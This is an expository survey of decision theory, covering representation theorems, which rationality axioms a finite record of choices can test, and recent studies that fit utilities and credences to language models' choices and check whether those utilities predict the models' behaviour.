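Easwaran proposes to reverse the usual order by taking credences and utilities as given and using them to determine which preferences an agent ought to have. His theory starts from the principle that an agent should prefer an act that has a better outcome in every state. It adds that a gain in some states exactly offsets an equal loss in other states of the same total probability.

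We can use these principles to advise the walker. Divide the possibilities into five equally probable cells, three with rain and two without. Leaving the umbrella yields utilities of 0, 0, 0, 10 and 10. If we take 6 from each of the last two cells and add 4 to each of the first three, the gains offset the losses, so leaving the umbrella is as good as getting 4 in every cell. Taking it yields 5 in every cell, so the walker should take it. Easwaran shows that, for acts with finite expected utility, his principles produce all the preferences that expected utility theory requires.

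The walker doesn't need a complete ranking of acts, because the theory concerns what the walker ought to prefer. The theory also allows unbounded utilities, which Savage's postulates exclude. Someone who dislikes risk might deny that equal gains and losses offset each other, and Easwaran suggests a modified theory could accommodate this view. His proposal offers a way to justify expected utility without the premise that Meacham and Weisberg attack. But it doesn't help an observer, who would have to know the walker's credences and utilities before applying it.

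It also does not decide between causal and evidential decision theory. In Newcomb's problem, if taking one box and taking both have the same states, "box full" and "box empty", then taking both is better in every state. Easwaran lets different acts have different sets of states, partly to avoid settling the problem this way.

### Credences about one's own acts

Levi and Wolfgang Spohn object that people can't have credences in their own acts while deciding what to do. *Does practical deliberation crowd out self-prediction?* (Rabinowicz 2002) examines their argument from betting.

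Suppose someone values a swim at 7, staying at home at 5, and each pound at 1, and can buy a ticket that pays £10 if they stay at home. Buying the ticket and staying at home is better than swimming if the profit is more than £2, so they will pay up to £8 for this ticket, and up to £98 for one that pays £100. These prices depend on how much more they value the swim, since anyone who buys a ticket can make sure it wins. If we treated the ratio of price to prize as their credence that they will stay at home, we would get 0.8 from the first ticket and 0.98 from the second.

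Levi and Spohn also argue that credences about one's own acts would be useless for choosing. This is plausible for evidential decision theory, since the credence that one will perform an act doesn't affect the act's news value.

But an agent's credence about what he will do can affect an act's efficacy value. In the story about Death, suppose the prediction of where the man will go is 90% reliable, and he has no other evidence of where Death will be. If a is his credence that he will go to Aleppo, his credence that Death will be there is 0.9a + 0.1(1 − a). When a is 0.8, this is 0.74, so causal decision theory recommends Damascus. When a is 0.2, it is 0.26, and the theory recommends Aleppo. If the man can't have a credence about where he will go, a causal theorist needs some other account of the man's credence about where Death will be.

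The theorems also differ over credences about acts: Bolker's and Joyce's require them, whereas Savage's assigns credences only to events. Elliott (2017), in *Probabilism, Representation Theorems, and Whether Deliberation Crowds out Prediction*, argues that this restriction creates difficulties for theorems in Savage's framework, both as accounts of what credences are and as arguments that credences should obey the laws of probability. If people do have credences about their own acts, a theorem that leaves those credences out can't describe everything people believe or show that all their credences ought to be probabilistic.

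Alan Hájek, in *Deliberation welcomes prediction* (2016), rejects the main arguments against having credences about one's own options while deliberating, and suggests several uses for them. But *Ramsey and Joyce on deliberation and prediction* presents the dispute as often terminological. If we follow Ramsey in defining credences by bets, people who are deliberating have no credences about their options. If credence is ordinary confidence, someone who is still deciding whether to swim can be fairly sure that they will, even though the price they would pay for a bet on it wouldn't show how sure they are.

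## Which conditions can a finite record of choices test?

The theorems concern rankings of infinitely many options, but an observer sees only finitely many choices. Dale (2022), in *The Model Theory of Falsification*, calls a theory falsifiable if some finite collection of observations is incompatible with it. The theory that preferences contain no cycles is falsifiable, because anyone who prefers B to A, C to B and A to C refutes it. An agent could violate other conditions without any finite record of its choices showing the violation.

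| Condition | Can a finite record refute it? | How, or why not |
|---|---|---|
| Transitivity | Yes | Three strict preferences form a cycle |
| Independence and Savage's P2 | Yes | Two choices are enough, as in Allais's experiment |
| Savage's P4 | Yes | Someone bets on the brown egg for a dollar but on the white one for a penny |
| Bolker's averaging | Yes, if the record ranks news | "A or B" ranks above both A and B |
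| Bolker's impartiality | Only if the record can show exact indifference | Two propositions pass the test for equal credences with one third proposition and fail it with another |
| Completeness | Not if the agent has to choose | The agent picks something whether or not it has a preference |
| Continuity | No | The agent might accept a smaller risk than any so far |
| Atomlessness and Savage's P6 | No | A proposition that nobody has managed to split may still split |
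| Overlap of utility scales (Fishburn, Joyce) | No | Some further prospect might connect the scales |
| Transitivity across suppositions (Joyce) | Not by choices | Nobody can offer the agent the options |

Someone who turns down £10 because it comes with a one-in-a-million chance of death may be violating continuity. But they might accept the £10 if the chance were one in a billion, and if they refused that too, they might still accept it at some smaller chance. A finite record of refusals therefore can't show that they violate continuity.

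### When an agent has no preference

A forced choice hides gaps in an agent's ranking. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, measure a model's completeness by the probability that it answers with one of the options offered. A model that didn't rank the options but always answered "A" or "B" would get a perfect score.

The small-improvement test is a direct way to find gaps in an agent's ranking. Suppose a donor can pay for two more people to learn to read or for two more people to live to sixty, and prefers neither. The donor may find the two projects equally good or may have no view about how they compare. To find out, we improve one project slightly, say by giving each new reader a free book. If the donor found the original projects equally good, the donor would prefer the improved reading project. If the donor still prefers neither, the donor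 did not find the original projects equally good. Since the donor didn't prefer either of them, the ranking has a gap.

This works only if the donor can express a lack of preference. A donor who has to choose each time might pick reading with books over reading alone, reading alone over longer lives, and longer lives over reading with books. An observer who assumes completeness will see a violation of transitivity. The observer could instead give the donor one project and offer to swap it for the other. A donor whose preferences have a gap may refuse to swap in either direction, even after books are added to the reading project, but so may a donor who is attached to whatever they already have.

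Blume, Easley and Halpern (*Constructive Decision Theory*, 2018) think that a theory of real agents has to allow gaps in an agent's preferences. They represent an agent with such gaps by sets of probability and utility functions rather than one of each.

### Two choices that no utilities fit

In a common version of Allais's experiment, someone chooses between options A and B, and then between C and D. The payoff of each option depends on which of a hundred numbered tickets they draw.

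| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| B | nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| C | $1 million | $1 million | nothing |
| D | nothing | $5 million | nothing |

Many people choose A and D. Writing u(0), u(1) and u(5) for the utilities of the three prizes, choosing A over B means:

u(1) > 0.01u(0) + 0.10u(5) + 0.89u(1)

Subtracting 0.89u(1) from both sides gives 0.11u(1) > 0.01u(0) + 0.10u(5). Choosing D over C means:

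0.90u(0) + 0.10u(5) > 0.11u(1) + 0.89u(0)

Subtracting 0.89u(0) from both sides gives 0.01u(0) + 0.10u(5) > 0.11u(1), which contradicts the first result. The same contradiction follows if we replace 0.01, 0.10 and 0.89 with any other credences, so it doesn't depend on the person trusting the stated odds. The two pairs differ only in the last column, where both options in each pair pay the same, so the choices violate P2.

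Savage admitted that he had first chosen A and D himself. After arranging the prizes by ticket, he decided that he had made a mistake and switched from D to C.

Another response is to describe the outcomes differently. Someone who wins nothing after turning down a certain million may feel much worse than someone who never had much chance of winning. If so, "nothing" in B is a different outcome from "nothing" in D. With utilities of 0 for ordinary nothing, 1 for $1 million and 1.2 for $5 million, A and D both maximise expected utility if the regretful nothing has a utility below −1. The two choices therefore refute P2 only if the observer is right about which outcomes the person regards as the same.

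The same issue arises for descriptions of options. Blume and colleagues discuss an experiment in which people chose between surgery and radiation for lung cancer. Of those who read how many patients out of a hundred would survive, 18% preferred radiation, compared with 44% of those who read equivalent figures for how many would die. In Blume and colleagues' theory the objects of choice are descriptions, so someone who doesn't notice that two descriptions are equivalent can rank them differently without violating any axiom.

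### Looking for credences that fit

If an observer already knows the agent's utilities, each choice gives a linear inequality in the agent's credences. Suppose a parcel will arrive on Monday, Tuesday or Wednesday, and the person waiting for it values small sums in proportion to their size. They prefer a bet that pays £1 if it comes on Monday to 40p for certain. They also prefer a £1 bet on Tuesday to 35p, and a £1 bet on Wednesday to 30p. Writing m, t and w for their credences in the three days, the observer has to solve:

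m > 0.40, t > 0.35, w > 0.30, m + t + w = 1

There is no solution, because the first three inequalities imply that the credences add up to more than 1.05. Any two of the choices would have been consistent. The person is also open to exploitation, since someone could sell them all three bets for £1.05 and would only ever pay out £1.

De Finetti proved that an agent's stated probabilities fit some probability function if and only if no combination of bets at the corresponding prices would guarantee the agent a loss. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, uses this theorem to score incoherence by the largest profit per unit staked that someone betting against the agent could guarantee. If the person stated probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.30 for the three days, the bettor would do best to put a third of the total stake on each day, for a guaranteed profit of about 0.017 per unit.

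If the person had preferred the Wednesday bet only to 20p, m could be anything between 0.40 and 0.45. When an agent passes the test, some credences fit its choices, but the record may only narrow them to a range.

### When credences and utilities are both unknown

If the observer doesn't know the utilities either, the inequalities are no longer linear, because each contains products of two unknowns, a credence and a utility. More records of choices also pass the test. *New developments in revealed preference theory* (Echenique 2019) gives the example of someone who buys more of a payout in the state where it costs more. This would be a mistake if the states were equally likely, but it makes sense for someone who thinks that state is more likely.

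Some records are still inconsistent with every credence. Suppose an experimenter sells rain tokens, which pay £1 if it rains on Saturday, and dry tokens, which pay £1 if it doesn't. A customer makes two purchases, and the experimenter carries out one of them, chosen at random.

| | Rain token | Dry token | The customer buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| First purchase | 20p | 10p | 2 rain, 1 dry |
| Second purchase | 10p | 20p | 4 rain, 8 dry |

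In the first purchase, the customer spent 50p but could have had 1 rain token and 2 dry ones for 40p. That would have been better unless the customer's credence in rain was above one half. In the second, the customer spent £2 but could have had 8 rain tokens and 4 dry ones for £1.60, which would have been better unless that credence was below one half. No credence fits both purchases, whatever the utility of money, provided it is the same in both kinds of weather. Echenique credits this test to Larry Epstein.

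Now suppose rain tokens cost 30p in the first purchase and 20p in the second, dry tokens cost 10p in both, and the customer buys the same numbers as before. Epstein's test finds no conflict, because in the second purchase the reversed bundle would have cost more. But a conflict remains if the customer is averse to risk, so that extra money is worth no more to them the more they have. A customer who has spent their budget as well as possible satisfies:

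price of rain token / price of dry token = [P(rain) · u′(r)] / [P(dry) · u′(d)]

Here r and d are the numbers of rain and dry tokens, and u′ is the utility of a little more money when that many tokens pay out. The price ratio is 3 in the first purchase and 2 in the second. Dividing the first equation by the second cancels the credences:

3/2 = [u′(2) / u′(1)] · [u′(8) / u′(4)]

Risk aversion means that neither ratio on the right can exceed 1, so their product can't be 3/2.

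Echenique and Kota Saito proved in 2015 that if a finite record contains no combination of purchases in which the credences cancel and the prices are inconsistent with risk aversion, then some credences and some risk-averse utility function fit the whole record. Taking logarithms turns the products of credence and utility into sums, so a computer can check for such combinations by solving linear inequalities.

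The theorem assumes that outcomes are sums of money and that money has the same utility in every state. Without the second assumption, the two purchases in the example no longer conflict. Both fit a credence of one half in rain if extra money has a utility of 1 on a dry day, 3 on a wet day when two tokens pay out, and 2 on a wet day when four do.

People rarely pass these tests exactly. *Ever since Ellsberg* (Dembo, Kariv and colleagues, 2026) analysed many such purchases by each of 154 people. There were three states, and the experimenters told participants the probability of only one, which was 1/3. Only 20 people's choices fit any utility function over bundles perfectly, and nobody's choices fit expected utility with equally likely states. Allowing unequal credences made little difference.

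Dembo and colleagues therefore score each person by how much the person's budgets would have to shrink to remove every conflict. A score of 0.9 means shrinking them by 10%. When the test was for expected utility, 28.6% of people scored above 0.9.

In another experiment, reported in *Decision Making under Uncertainty*, Echenique, Imai and Saito (2019) found that most people's choices fit some utility function. People responded to prices in the direction that expected utility predicts, but not strongly enough to fit the theory. A model in which people judge each option by the worst of several probability functions did no better. In Dembo and colleagues' experiment, however, a related model of aversion to unknown probabilities fit 42.9% of subjects better than any utility function that treats the three states as equally likely, and fit another 44.8% less well.

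### A sensible ranking that no credences fit

Savage's first five postulates yield a ranking of events by likelihood that is complete, transitive and additive, but some rankings with these properties fit no probability function. *Belief as Willingness to Bet* (2014) recounts that Charles Kraft, John Pratt and Abraham Seidenberg proved this in 1959 with an example that has only five states, refuting a conjecture by de Finetti.

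We can build one with a race between five horses. Suppose a gambler ranks groups of horses almost exactly as if A, B, C, D and E had chances of 1/24, 2/24, 5/24, 6/24 and 10/24 of winning. On those numbers, there are only four ties between groups with no horse in common. The gambler breaks them like this:

| More likely to contain the winner | Less likely | Chance of each on the original numbers |
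|---|---|---|
| A, C | D | 6/24 |
| A, D | B, C | 7/24 |
| C, D | A, E | 11/24 |
| B, E | A, C, D | 12/24 |

The ranking is still transitive, and it remains additive because the gambler breaks a tie the same way when we add the same horses to both sides. But no credences can match this ranking. A, C and D each appear twice in each column, and B and E each appear once in each, so the credences in the two columns must have the same total. Yet each group in the first column is ranked as more likely than the group beside it, so the first column's total would have to be larger.

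Any three of these comparisons fit some credences, so an observer would need all four to find the conflict. According to *Simplicial Complexes Obtained from Qualitative Probability Orders* (2011), a conflict of this kind requires at least four comparisons and at least five states.

Cancellation conditions exclude such rankings. They apply to two equally long lists of events in which each state appears as often in one list as in the other. If each event on the first list is at least as likely as its counterpart on the second, none of them can be strictly more likely. Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg proved that an additive ranking fits a probability function exactly when it satisfies this condition for lists of every length. *Revealed Invariant Preference* (2024) describes the result as an infinite system of conditions, but an observer with a finite record can look for credences that satisfy every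 comparison by solving another system of linear inequalities. Halpern and Piermont's first axiom applies the same idea to lists of interventions.

Savage doesn't need the longer cancellation conditions because P6, together with his other postulates, guarantees a probability function. So adding P6 to the first five postulates rules out the gambler's four comparisons, which those five allow on their own, even though no finite record can refute P6 by itself.

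Other structural conditions add nothing that an observer could test. One is separability, which requires a countable set of options such that whenever the agent prefers one option to another, some member of the set ranks between them or level with one of them. Dale proves that adding separability to any theory of preference that can be stated in first-order logic never creates a new way to refute the theory. It is less clear whether continuity adds anything testable. Andrews writes that continuity conditions have no content for finite collections of options. But Ghosh, Khan and Uyanık (2022), in *Continuity Postulates and Solvability Axioms in Economic Theory and in Mathematical Psychology*, quote a warning from Veronika Köbberling and Peter Wakker that nobody has clearly identified all of continuity's implications for finite data.

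### When choices vary

An agent may answer the same question differently on different occasions, and then a single cycle proves little. To interpret the record, the observer needs a noise model, which specifies how often an agent with given preferences picks the worse option. In the logit model:

Probability of choosing X over Y = 1 / (1 + e^(−[U(X) − U(Y)]/τ))

The larger τ is, the noisier the choices. Suppose A, B and C have utilities of 1, 0.5 and 0, and τ is 1. The agent chooses A over B 62% of the time, B over C 62% of the time, and A over C 73% of the time. An observer who records one choice from each pair sees a cycle about 21% of the time, even though the agent's utilities rank the options transitively. If τ is 0.5, this falls to about 13%.

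Repeating each choice many times gives frequencies, but how to interpret them depends on the noise model. Suppose another agent also prefers A to B and B to C, but chooses the option it likes less 38% of the time, whatever the options are. It will choose A over B and B over C as often as the first agent, but A over C only 62% of the time. An observer who assumed the logit model would think something was wrong with this agent's preferences.

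Allais's choices are easier to interpret. For an expected utility maximiser, the utility gap between A and B equals the gap between C and D. If the rate of error depends only on the size of the gap, the agent should choose A as often as C. An agent that chose A 80% of the time and C 60% of the time might find the second pair harder to compare. But if it chose C only 40% of the time, noise could not reconcile its choices with expected utility, provided that it picks the better option of each pair more than half the time.

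The noise model is an assumption when the agent is a person, but a language model's noise is known to have the logit form, because the model gives each possible next token (a word or part of a word) a score and then samples according to those scores, with its temperature setting as τ. Buchanan and Foster can therefore read the scores directly from models whose internal workings are public. But the known noise includes only the randomness of sampling. If reordering the options changes the scores themselves, the observer still has to decide whether to count the change as noise or as a violation.

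### What the causal theorems add

The bets on the parcel are inconsistent only if the person's credence in each day is the same whichever bet they take. Someone who maximises news value and regards their own hunches as evidence might have credence 0.45 in Monday conditional on betting on Monday, 0.40 in Tuesday conditional on betting on Tuesday, and 0.35 in Wednesday conditional on betting on Wednesday. All three choices then make sense, so an agent with coherent credences may fail the test because it treats its acts as evidence.

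Joyce's theorem covers both causal and evidential agents, which makes it harder to refute. Choices reveal only how an agent ranks its acts, each on the supposition that it performs that act. If the observer knows nothing about what the agent expects from each act, any transitive record will fit, because the observer can always suppose that the agent expects better results from the acts it prefers.

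Most of the theorem's content concerns comparisons across different suppositions, which an observer can test only by asking the agent. The agent could refute transitivity across suppositions by reporting a cycle, but even a very long interview couldn't refute the overlap condition, since two suppositions that seem unconnected might each overlap with a third. The technical clause in Joyce's fifth axiom is even harder to test. As *A Representation Theorem for Causal Decision Theory* states it, the clause could fail only if there were uncountably many suppositions and, for any two of them, the agent ranked everything under one above everything under the other.

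Halpern and Piermont's theorem is easier to test by choice, at least in a simulation, where an experimenter can let the agent set any variable directly. But they define causal beliefs by indifference, and a forced choice between two interventions doesn't reveal indifference, because the agent will pick one even if it thinks the second would change nothing. The experimenter could add a small payment to each intervention in turn and see whether the agent always takes the money. If it does, that shows only that any preference between the interventions is worth less than the payment.

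## Do language models' choices reveal stable credences and utilities?

A researcher can ask a language model thousands of questions, which few human subjects would tolerate, and can ask each in a fresh session so that no answer influences the next. Since 2025, researchers have used such questions to fit utilities to models' choices and have begun to check whether models act on the probabilities they state.

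The results support claims of different strengths. A model may give the same answers to repeated or reworded questions and still violate an axiom such as transitivity. Its answers may also satisfy the axioms but be unrelated to how it behaves when nobody is asking about its preferences.

### From paired choices to utilities

*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) started much of this work. The researchers assembled 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". They showed a model two at a time, labelled A and B, asked which state of the world it would prefer, and told it to reply with only the letter. The prompt presents both options as observations about the world, so the answers rank pieces of news, as preferences do in Jeffrey's theory, but they don't show whether the model would choose its own acts by news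 value or by efficacy value.

Mazeika and colleagues asked about each pair in both orders and pooled the answers. They then fitted a random-utility model, which treats the utility of an outcome as varying a little each time the agent considers it. In their version, named after the psychologist L. L. Thurstone, the utility of X follows a normal distribution with mean μ(X) and variance σ²(X), and the agent picks whichever option happens to have the higher utility at that moment:

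Probability of choosing X over Y = Φ( [μ(X) − μ(Y)] / √[σ²(X) + σ²(Y)] )

Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. Suppose every variance is 0.5, and a model chooses a horse over a kayak 84% of the time and a kayak over $10 84% of the time. Since Φ(1) is about 0.84, the mean utilities in each pair differ by 1. The mean utilities of the horse and $10 therefore differ by 2, so the model should choose the horse over $10 about 98% of the time.

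Researchers can test the fit by leaving out some of the pairs, fitting utilities to the rest, and counting how often those utilities correctly predict the model's choices in the omitted pairs. The predictions will mostly be right if a single ranking explains the model's choices. A prediction fails if, for example, the model completes a cycle by choosing $10 over the horse.

The gap between two of these utilities measures how reliably the model picks one outcome over the other, whereas von Neumann and Morgenstern measured a gap by the gambles an agent would accept. The horse, the kayak and $10 have evenly spaced utilities in the example, but to learn whether the model is indifferent between the kayak and a coin toss for the horse or $10, we would have to offer it that choice.

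### What *Utility Engineering* found

Mazeika and colleagues tested 23 models on lotteries and found that the fitted utility of a lottery was closer to the expected utility of its prizes in more capable models. The same was true when the prompt didn't state the odds. For example, the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election was roughly the expected utility of the individual candidates winning. Jeffrey's equation requires this too, because the news that a Democrat has won is a disjunction of more specific pieces of news. But this comparison tests the utilities and the candidates' probabilities together, so it doesn't isolate the model's credences.

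Cycles were rare in the largest models, appearing in fewer than 1% of the sampled triples of outcomes. The fitted utilities also predicted choices better in larger models. Simple statistical models could predict the utilities from a language model's internal activity, and their accuracy approached that of the direct fit as the language models grew. This suggests that something like the ranking exists inside the language model as well as in its answers.

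The researchers also asked questions without listing any options, such as which painting the model would save from a fire at a particular museum. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. That is well above chance when there are many paintings, but the utilities don't explain a large share of the answers.

The most striking results were exchange rates between lives. For each group of people, Mazeika and colleagues fitted a curve to the utility of saving N of them:

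U(N) = a ln(N) + b

Suppose a is 0.5 for two countries, while b is 1.15 for the first and 0 for the second. Saving one person in the first country then has about the same utility as saving ten in the second, because 0.5 × ln(10) is about 1.15. By this method, GPT-4o valued one Japanese life at roughly ten American lives. Mazeika and colleagues note that the same model may deny any such preference when asked directly.

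### Does the order of the options decide the answers?

Mazeika and colleagues tested whether these numbers depend on how the questions are asked. For GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, they translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, rephrased the request, replaced the labels A and B with others, and placed the questions after a long, irrelevant programming task. The fitted utilities remained highly correlated across all these changes.

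The effect of option order is harder to dismiss. Buchanan and Foster gave twelve models pairs of identical investment portfolios. On a scale from 0 (always choosing the same label) to 1 (choosing both equally often), nine models scored below 0.1, which corresponds to choosing one label more than 95% of the time. A bias between identical options is harmless, but one that strong can also decide a choice between options that differ slightly.

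Pooling choices from both orders removes only part of the order effect. Suppose a model's score for X is 1 higher than its score for Y on merit, and whichever option comes first gets a bonus of 2. X then leads by 3 when it comes first and trails by 1 when it comes second. If the model always chooses the option with the higher score, it picks the first option both times, and the pooled choices are tied. If it samples at a temperature of 1, it chooses X 95% of the time when X is first and 27% of the time when X is second, for an average of 61%. Without the bonus, it would choose X 73% of the time.

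An observer who can read the scores can recover the true gap by subtracting one lead from the other and halving the result, as Buchanan and Foster do: (3 − 1)/2 = 1. An observer who sees only the answers will underestimate the gap, but will still get the direction of the preference right as long as the bonus is the same for every option. So order effects can distort the size of fitted utilities more than their ranking.

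### When the task changes

Changing the model's task affects its choices more than changing the wording of the question does. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, collected more than 1.2 million choices from five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 3.3 70B. Sometimes they asked the question on its own, as earlier studies had. At other times they told the model that it was writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script, and had to choose between the options to complete the piece.

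They fitted utilities to 50 outcomes. The broad order of the categories was stable across tasks, but the order within categories often changed, and the median shift in exchange rates was a factor of 2.47. Both results are compatible with the high correlations in *Utility Engineering*. On the curves in the example above, a change of only 0.45 in b multiplies the exchange rate by about 2.5. Such a change would hardly affect a ranking in which utilities run from −3 to 3, but it would turn a rate of ten lives to one into four to one or twenty-five to one.

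Trhlik and colleagues also had the models compare 15 countries on six traits, such as vibes and life expectancy. For each model and trait, they compared the choices made in every pair of tasks. The choices differed significantly in 37% of the 300 comparisons, when chance alone would produce about 5%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive to the task, with 33 significant differences out of 60. Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest model, was the least sensitive, with 15.

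A defender of stable utilities could reply that the options were different. Praising Brazil in a video blog is a different act from praising it in a school essay, and a person with steady tastes might write different things for different readers. Savage similarly said that a tennis racket is an act whose value depends on where the picnic is. But this reply also applies to the bare question. If a model's choice in a blog script reflects what suits a blog script, its choice in a questionnaire may reflect what suits a questionnaire. Trhlik and colleagues found that the bare question produced its own distinct pattern of answers rather than an average of the others, so there is little reason to treat those answers as the model's real preferences.

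### Scores on the axioms

Buchanan and Foster tested twelve models, ranging from Qwen3 8B to GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each option was a portfolio with a stated expected return and standard deviation (the typical spread around that return), and the model had to answer immediately with a single letter. They scored six conditions from 0 to 1 and corrected the scores for the position of the options, except on completeness and reflexivity.

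| Condition | What the model has to do | Lowest and highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Answer with one of the labels offered | 0.758 to 1.000 |
| Reflexivity | Choose equally often between identical portfolios | 0.000 to 0.836 |
| Monotonicity | Favour a portfolio with a higher return and less risk | 1.000 for all |
| Transitivity | Avoid cycles among three portfolios | 0.857 to 1.000 |
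| Continuity | Switch preference somewhere between a better and a worse portfolio | 1.000 wherever scored |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | Keep the same odds between two portfolios when a worse third one joins them | 0.122 to 0.920 |

The perfect continuity scores are weaker evidence of continuity than they appear. The test starts with one portfolio the model ranks above a reference portfolio and one it ranks below, so the model's preference has to switch somewhere between the two.

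The last condition differs from von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence axiom, despite the similar name. Suppose a model chooses portfolio A twice as often as B. If the researcher adds a portfolio that is worse than both, the model should still choose A twice as often as B. A score of 0.5 corresponds to a threefold change in those odds. GPT-4o scored 0.301 and Gemma 4 31B scored 0.122, so adding a worse portfolio changed the odds substantially for both models. The independence axiom concerns mixing lotteries, but none of the six conditions does, so a model could score 1 on all of them and still make Allais's choices.

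Buchanan and Foster then assumed that the models maximise the expected value of a quadratic utility function, which reduces to:

V = μ − β(σ² + μ²)

Here μ is the expected return, σ is the standard deviation and β measures aversion to risk. Every model was risk averse, with β between about 0.003 and 0.011. If the choice is between a return of 6% with a standard deviation of 15% and a return of 10% with a standard deviation of 30%, an agent prefers the safer portfolio when β is above 4/739, or about 0.0054. GPT-4o mini, with a fitted β of 0.004, should therefore favour the riskier portfolio, and GPT-4o, with a fitted β of 0.007, should favour the safer one. For models with public scores, the formula accounts for between 89% and 98% of the variation in the gaps between scores, so the fitted utilities describe the models well within this narrow set of choices.

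In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) tested the four axioms behind von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, including the independence axiom that Buchanan and Foster left out. Across several model families and sizes, models that reasoned before answering satisfied the axioms more often than models that didn't. Tak and colleagues conclude that models without reasoning often fail even basic requirements of rationality, and that estimating utilities for them makes little sense.

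They then studied a small reasoning model, Qwen3 4B, in more detail. When it chose between a certain sum and a gamble, it switched to the gamble at almost exactly the point where the gamble's expected payout exceeded the certain sum. It therefore behaved as if the utility of money were proportional to its amount, whereas the larger Qwen3 models in Buchanan and Foster's study, which answered immediately, were risk-averse. The tasks also differed, so reasoning may not fully explain the difference in risk attitudes. But a model that calculates expected payouts will satisfy the axioms simply because the arithmetic does, and some of the tasks in *Sparks of Rationality* gave the model an explicit goal. Passing such a test shows that a model can apply expected utility theory, but it is weaker evidence that the model had a settled preference before it began to calculate.

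Qwen3's attitude to risk was also easy to change. When a prompt told it to be afraid, it almost never gambled, whatever the odds. Without such a prompt, it strongly preferred a gamble with a known 50% chance of winning to one with unknown odds. That preference alone is consistent with maximizing expected utility, since the model's credence that the second gamble would win might have been below one half. If it also preferred the known odds when the second gamble paid out on the opposite result, no single credence function would fit both choices.

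### Utilities that don't motivate

People usually work harder to get things they want. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether language models do too.

The researchers first fitted utilities to the choices of seven models, including DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5. The outcomes fell into four groups: saving the lives of people of various religions, saving the lives of people of various nationalities, saving the lives of animals of various species, and political policies. For each model and group, the researchers fitted utilities to the choices from 95% of the pairs of outcomes and used them to predict the choices from the other 5%. Mean accuracy over the 28 fits was 0.944, and the lowest was 0.889.

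Some of those predictions were easy because the outcomes in the first three groups differed in how many lives they saved as well as whose, and every model almost always preferred to save more lives of the same kind. But accuracy for policies, which have no such numbers, was still 0.921. The models' answers therefore fit stable rankings when the question format stays the same.

Zhou and Ackerman then asked the models to write essays, grant proposal abstracts and reports on technical failures, and to translate passages from Chinese. The prompt described a competition and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. Each comparison used two prompts that differed only in the promised outcome, which came from the top third of that model's ranking in one prompt and the bottom third in the other. A panel of three other language models, which didn't see the promise,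 judged which entry was better.

| First version of the prompt | Second version | How often the first produced the better entry |
|---|---|---|
| Promises an outcome the model ranks high | Promises an outcome it ranks low | 51.2% |
| Urges the model to do its best | Doesn't | 76.8% |
| Calls the model "world-class" at the task | Calls it "skilled" | 61.2% |
| Promises a harmful outcome | Promises nothing | 40.5% |

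The figures leave out ties, which made up more than half of the 8,400 comparisons in the first row. The 51.2% is statistically indistinguishable from chance, and none of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable effect. Entries were no better when the gap in fitted utility was larger. Letting the models reason before they wrote essays made no difference. Promising a high-ranked outcome did not improve on the ordinary prompt from the second row. Urging the models to do their best did, so they had room to improve.

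Zhou and Ackerman found that utility had no significant effect on essay quality in any of the four groups of outcomes. This is especially odd for the policies. DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4 mini both ranked a nationwide ban on abortion last, and if those rankings expressed desires, one would expect the models to write a worse essay when winning would help bring about the ban.

Another possible explanation is that the models didn't believe the sponsor. What an agent stands to gain from effort depends on both the utility of the prize and the agent's credence that better work would bring the prize about. A model that didn't believe the sponsor would therefore have no reason to try harder, however much it wanted the outcome. The last row of the table is some evidence against this, because the models wrote worse entries when winning would have funded something harmful. But training models to avoid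 harmful requests might produce that reaction even if they had no view about what the sponsor would do. A test in which the model could see its earlier work producing the promised outcomes would help distinguish disbelief from indifference.

Whatever the explanation, an observer who relied on the fitted utilities would have predicted the models' behaviour wrongly. The gap may be narrower for other kinds of behaviour. Zhou and Ackerman report that Slama and colleagues (2026) found that models' preferences predicted their advice about donations and their pattern of refusals, but had mixed effects or none on their task performance. Giving advice about a cause is much closer to ranking it than writing a good translation is. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) reports that earlier comparisons of models' stated values with their choices also found substantial differences.

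Zhou and Ackerman couldn't afford to test the latest frontier models. *Utility Engineering* found that several signs of coherence grew stronger with scale, so the gap between utilities and effort may not be the same in larger models.

### Does a model act on the probabilities it states?

Asking a model for its credence is the simplest way to learn it, but the number it gives may have little to do with its decisions. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) devised a way to test whether the two are related without knowing the model's utilities.

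Suppose a model reads the records of many patients. In one session it states the probability that a patient has heart disease, and in a separate session it decides whether to diagnose the disease. Take 100 patients to whom it gave a probability of 0.3. If 0.3 is the credence it acts on, and it values a correct diagnosis equally in all cases, then diagnosing the disease has the same expected utility for each of these patients. The model may still diagnose some and not others, because its choices are noisy, but the noise has nothing to do with who is ill. So the disease should be equally common in both groups. Imagine that the researchers find this instead:

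| Decision | Patients | Actually ill | Share ill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnoses the disease | 40 | 20 | 50% |
| Rules it out | 60 | 10 | 17% |

The model makes different decisions for patients with the same stated probability. Something in the records must have affected those decisions without being reflected in the figure of 0.3.

The formal condition is that the action and the truth are independent, given the stated probability. It applies to any agent whose choices are a noisy version of expected utility maximisation, including agents that follow the logit model. It doesn't require the stated probabilities to be accurate. If half the patients in both groups had been ill, the stated probabilities would have been badly wrong, but the language model would still have met the condition.

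Yamin and colleagues measure the size of a failure by how much the action improves predictions of the truth. In the example, someone who predicts 0.3 for every patient has an average squared error of 0.21. Someone who also knows the model's decisions can predict 0.5 for the first group and 0.17 for the second, which lowers the error by 13%, to about 0.18.

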